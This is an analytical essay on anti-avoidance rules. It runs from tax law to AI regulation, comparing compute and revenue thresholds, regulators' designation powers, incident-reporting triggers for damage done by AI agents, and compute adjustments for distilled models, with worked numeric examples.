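A *general anti-avoidance rule* lets the tax authority disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax, even if it was invented after the law passed and no specific rule covers it. American courts use two related tests. They ask whether the taxpayer had a reason other than tax (the business-purpose doctrine) and whether the arrangement changed anything apart from the tax bill (the economic-substance doctrine). For the second test, they often check whether the arrangement could have made a profit before tax. Suppose a company pays 10 in fees to pass money through three subsidiaries and saves 50 in tax. It gains 40 after tax but loses 10 before tax, so the authority can tax it as if the money had never moved.

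A general anti-avoidance rule can catch unforeseen schemes because it describes the purpose and result of avoidance rather than the method. It can also keep the rest of the law short, because the legislature doesn't have to add a clause each time an adviser finds a gap.

General anti-avoidance rules seem to reduce tax avoidance. In *The general anti-avoidance rule*, Cowx and Kerr (2024) found that corporate tax avoidance fell when countries adopted or strengthened such a rule. The fall was largest among firms that had previously avoided the most tax and in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof. Governments that pass these rules may also be hiring more tax inspectors, which could explain part of the fall.

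*An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines* (Weisbach, 2002) explains why these doctrines can make a tax system more efficient. If people can easily shelter income, they respond to a higher tax rate by sheltering more of it. A doctrine that makes sheltering harder weakens that response, so the government can raise the same revenue with less waste. But no doctrine identifies avoidance perfectly, and taxpayers respond to the doctrines in wasteful ways. For instance, a company might add a small, pointless business to a tax shelter so that the shelter appears to have substance.

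Purpose is hard to prove because most actions have more than one. The American ban on structuring works reasonably well because few people have another reason to deposit 9,000 dollars at each of five banks in one afternoon. A developer that trains a smaller AI model escapes a duty but also saves electricity and chips, and a careful lawyer will make sure that its emails mention only the savings.

Authorities can look for something easier to observe, such as profit before tax, but this may be a poor guide. O'Reilly, in *Economics and Economic Substance*, argues that the economic-substance doctrine has no basis in economics, because a transaction that is profitable only after tax doesn't necessarily waste anything. For example, a wind farm that is profitable only because of a tax credit may be what the legislature wanted. Jellum (2015) raises a legal objection in *Dodging the Taxman*, arguing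 that the U.S. Treasury's anti-abuse regulation is unconstitutional.

Even a fairly accurate test of purpose can flag more innocent firms than guilty ones. Suppose 1,000 firms are below a threshold and 50 of them stayed there on purpose. A test that catches 80 percent of those 50 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 950 will flag 40 guilty firms and about 48 innocent ones. Making firms prove their innocence would catch more of the guilty, but also more innocent firms that kept poor records.

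Adding more such rules brings diminishing returns. *More Is Not Always Better*, by Koch, Rehrl and Spengel, assesses the many measures the European Union has adopted since 2015. The measures closed particular channels for shifting profits, but the extra revenue appears limited compared with the added complexity, compliance costs and distortion of investment.

### Several indicators and a power to designate

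A law with more than one indicator is harder to game if meeting any one of them triggers its duties than if a case must meet them all. California reserves SB 53's heaviest duties for developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so a developer can escape them by getting under whichever is easier. Suppose it would cost a developer $4 million to get under a compute threshold, $3 million to get under a spending threshold and $6 million to get under a limit on users. If the duties apply only to developers above all three, escaping them costs $3 million. If they apply to developers above any one, escaping them means getting under all three, which costs $13 million.

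The stricter version also burdens more harmless developers. If each indicator wrongly covers 5 percent of them, and the errors are unrelated, three indicators together wrongly cover about 14 percent. Developers near a threshold also have to measure three quantities instead of one. If each measurement costs $100,000 and 200 developers have to make it, the second and third indicators add $40 million, mostly for developers that were never going to game the threshold.

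If regulators can designate cases below a threshold, actors gain less by staying under it. Suppose a developer would save $20 million by avoiding the duties and would have to spend $13 million to stay below the threshold. Without designation, staying below is worthwhile. If officials would designate the developer anyway in 40 percent of cases, the expected saving falls to $12 million, which is less than the cost. The European Commission can designate AI models this way. A short registration form for every model above a tenth of the threshold would help it find models to designate, but would add some paperwork for developers with no other duty.

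Harmless developers also bear some of this risk. A company with a 3 percent chance of being designated by mistake faces an expected cost of $600,000, even if it has never tried to avoid designation. Published criteria and a quick appeal would lower that cost, but a determined developer would also learn from them what to avoid.

### Three triggers for the same AI incidents

Suppose one developer's AI agents break into other companies' systems once a month. The first break-in does $10 million of damage, and each later one does $5 million more than the last. The twelfth does $65 million, and the total for the year is $450 million. The government could use any of three rules:

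- A single-incident trigger requires a report when one event does more than $100 million of damage.
- A rolling total requires a report when all the events of the past twelve months together do more than $200 million.
- A graded duty requires a quarterly summary of every event, however small, and a separate report within 15 days if an event does more than $25 million.

Under the graded duty, officials get the first summary after month 3, covering losses of $10 million, $15 million and $20 million. They get a separate report in month 5, when an event does $30 million of damage. The rolling total passes its limit in month 8, at $220 million. The single-incident trigger doesn't apply until month 20, when one event does $105 million of damage and the developer's agents have done $1.15 billion in damage altogether.

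Lowering the single-incident trigger to $25 million would also produce a report in month 5. But monthly events of $20 million each would never reach that trigger, though they would push the rolling total over $200 million in month 11.

The developer could escape the single-incident trigger in month 20 by describing the event as two break-ins, since the agents attacked two companies. Understating every loss by 20 percent would delay the single-incident trigger from month 20 to month 25, but the rolling total only from month 8 to month 9. The rolling total is more vulnerable to splitting among companies. If three subsidiaries each ran a third of the agents and caused a third of the damage, none would pass $200 million until month 15. A law can prevent this by counting affiliates together. The total should also cover any twelve-month period rather than a calendar year, or a developer could cause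 $190 million of damage in December and another $190 million in January without having to report.

Under the graded duty, a developer that valued the $30 million event at $24 million would avoid the separate report, but the event would still appear in the next summary. A dishonest developer would gain more by leaving events out, or by burying the serious ones among thousands of trivial ones. The fine would have to be large enough to deter omissions. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If inspectors found one omission in ten, the expected fine per omission would be at most $100,000, which is very little for a large AI company. Officials could also check summaries against victims' accounts. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that California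 has to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents.

Designs that warn earlier also raise more false alarms. Suppose 50 other developers have ordinary mishaps that cost $2 million each and aren't getting worse. Forty-eight of them have 20 mishaps a year, and the other two have 120 each because far more people use their models. The single-incident trigger produces no false alarms. The rolling total produces two, for the popular developers, whose mishaps add up to $240 million each. A limit that rose with the number of users would prevent those two false alarms, but it would also let a popular model do more damage before anyone had to report it. The graded duty produces 200 summaries a year, covering 1,200 mishaps. At half an hour per mishap, reading them would take 600 hours, or about four months of one official's time.

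That workload is manageable, but real developers could have millions of minor events. Singer and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how to triage incident information. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for focusing on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks, although it says the definition of a frontier model could be better. A narrow law is easy to follow and lets officials take every report seriously, but in this example they would get no report for more than a year and a half.

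The rolling total and the graded duty work better together. Officials can't verify a total without records of the small events, and they may not read the summaries unless the total obliges someone to act. The summaries would also let officials add up damage across unrelated developers, which neither of the other rules allows.

### When nobody is gaming the rule

These remedies do much less for a threshold that technology has outgrown. If a dangerous model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and the law applies only from 10²⁶, an honest auditor would only confirm that the law doesn't cover it. Covering that model would require changing the threshold or the way operations are counted.

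Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose adjusting the count of a model's training compute for techniques that produce the same ability with less of it. For a model built from an existing one, such as by distillation, they suggest multiplying the count by up to ten. The distilled student in the earlier example took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. With the full adjustment, it would count as 9 × 10²⁵, far above the threshold. They would also adjust for the compute a model uses when answering, since using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount can usually replace about 99 percent of the training compute.

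This method would cover efficient models whatever their developers intended, but the corrections are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings. The corrections will also become outdated as techniques improve, and some contain new thresholds. For example, for a now-revoked US executive order, they recommended counting fine-tuning (further training on specialized data) only if it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute. A developer could stay under that threshold by splitting the fine-tuning into two rounds of 14 percent each, unless officials added them together.

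California considered tying the threshold to a model's ability instead. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The effective compute threshold would have fallen automatically as training became more efficient. But developers would have had to predict a model's test scores before training it, and lawmakers dropped the idea from the final bill.

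Two of the other remedies, safety margins and graded duties, help for a while. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a threshold set at a quarter of the dangerous level will hold for about two years. Under graded duties, a model that has slipped below the top tier may still have to meet the requirements of a lower one.

Regulators need a new measure to catch a harm that the existing threshold doesn't measure. The H20 chip's strength was its memory, so a lower limit on processing power would have caught it only along with many weaker chips. Officials with a broad power of designation can act on a danger that lawmakers didn't foresee, and summaries of small incidents may reveal such a danger. But developers will answer only the questions on the reporting form. If those questions cover only deaths and financial losses, officials won't learn from the answers that people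 have stopped trusting what they read, or that no one in a ministry can explain its decisions any more.
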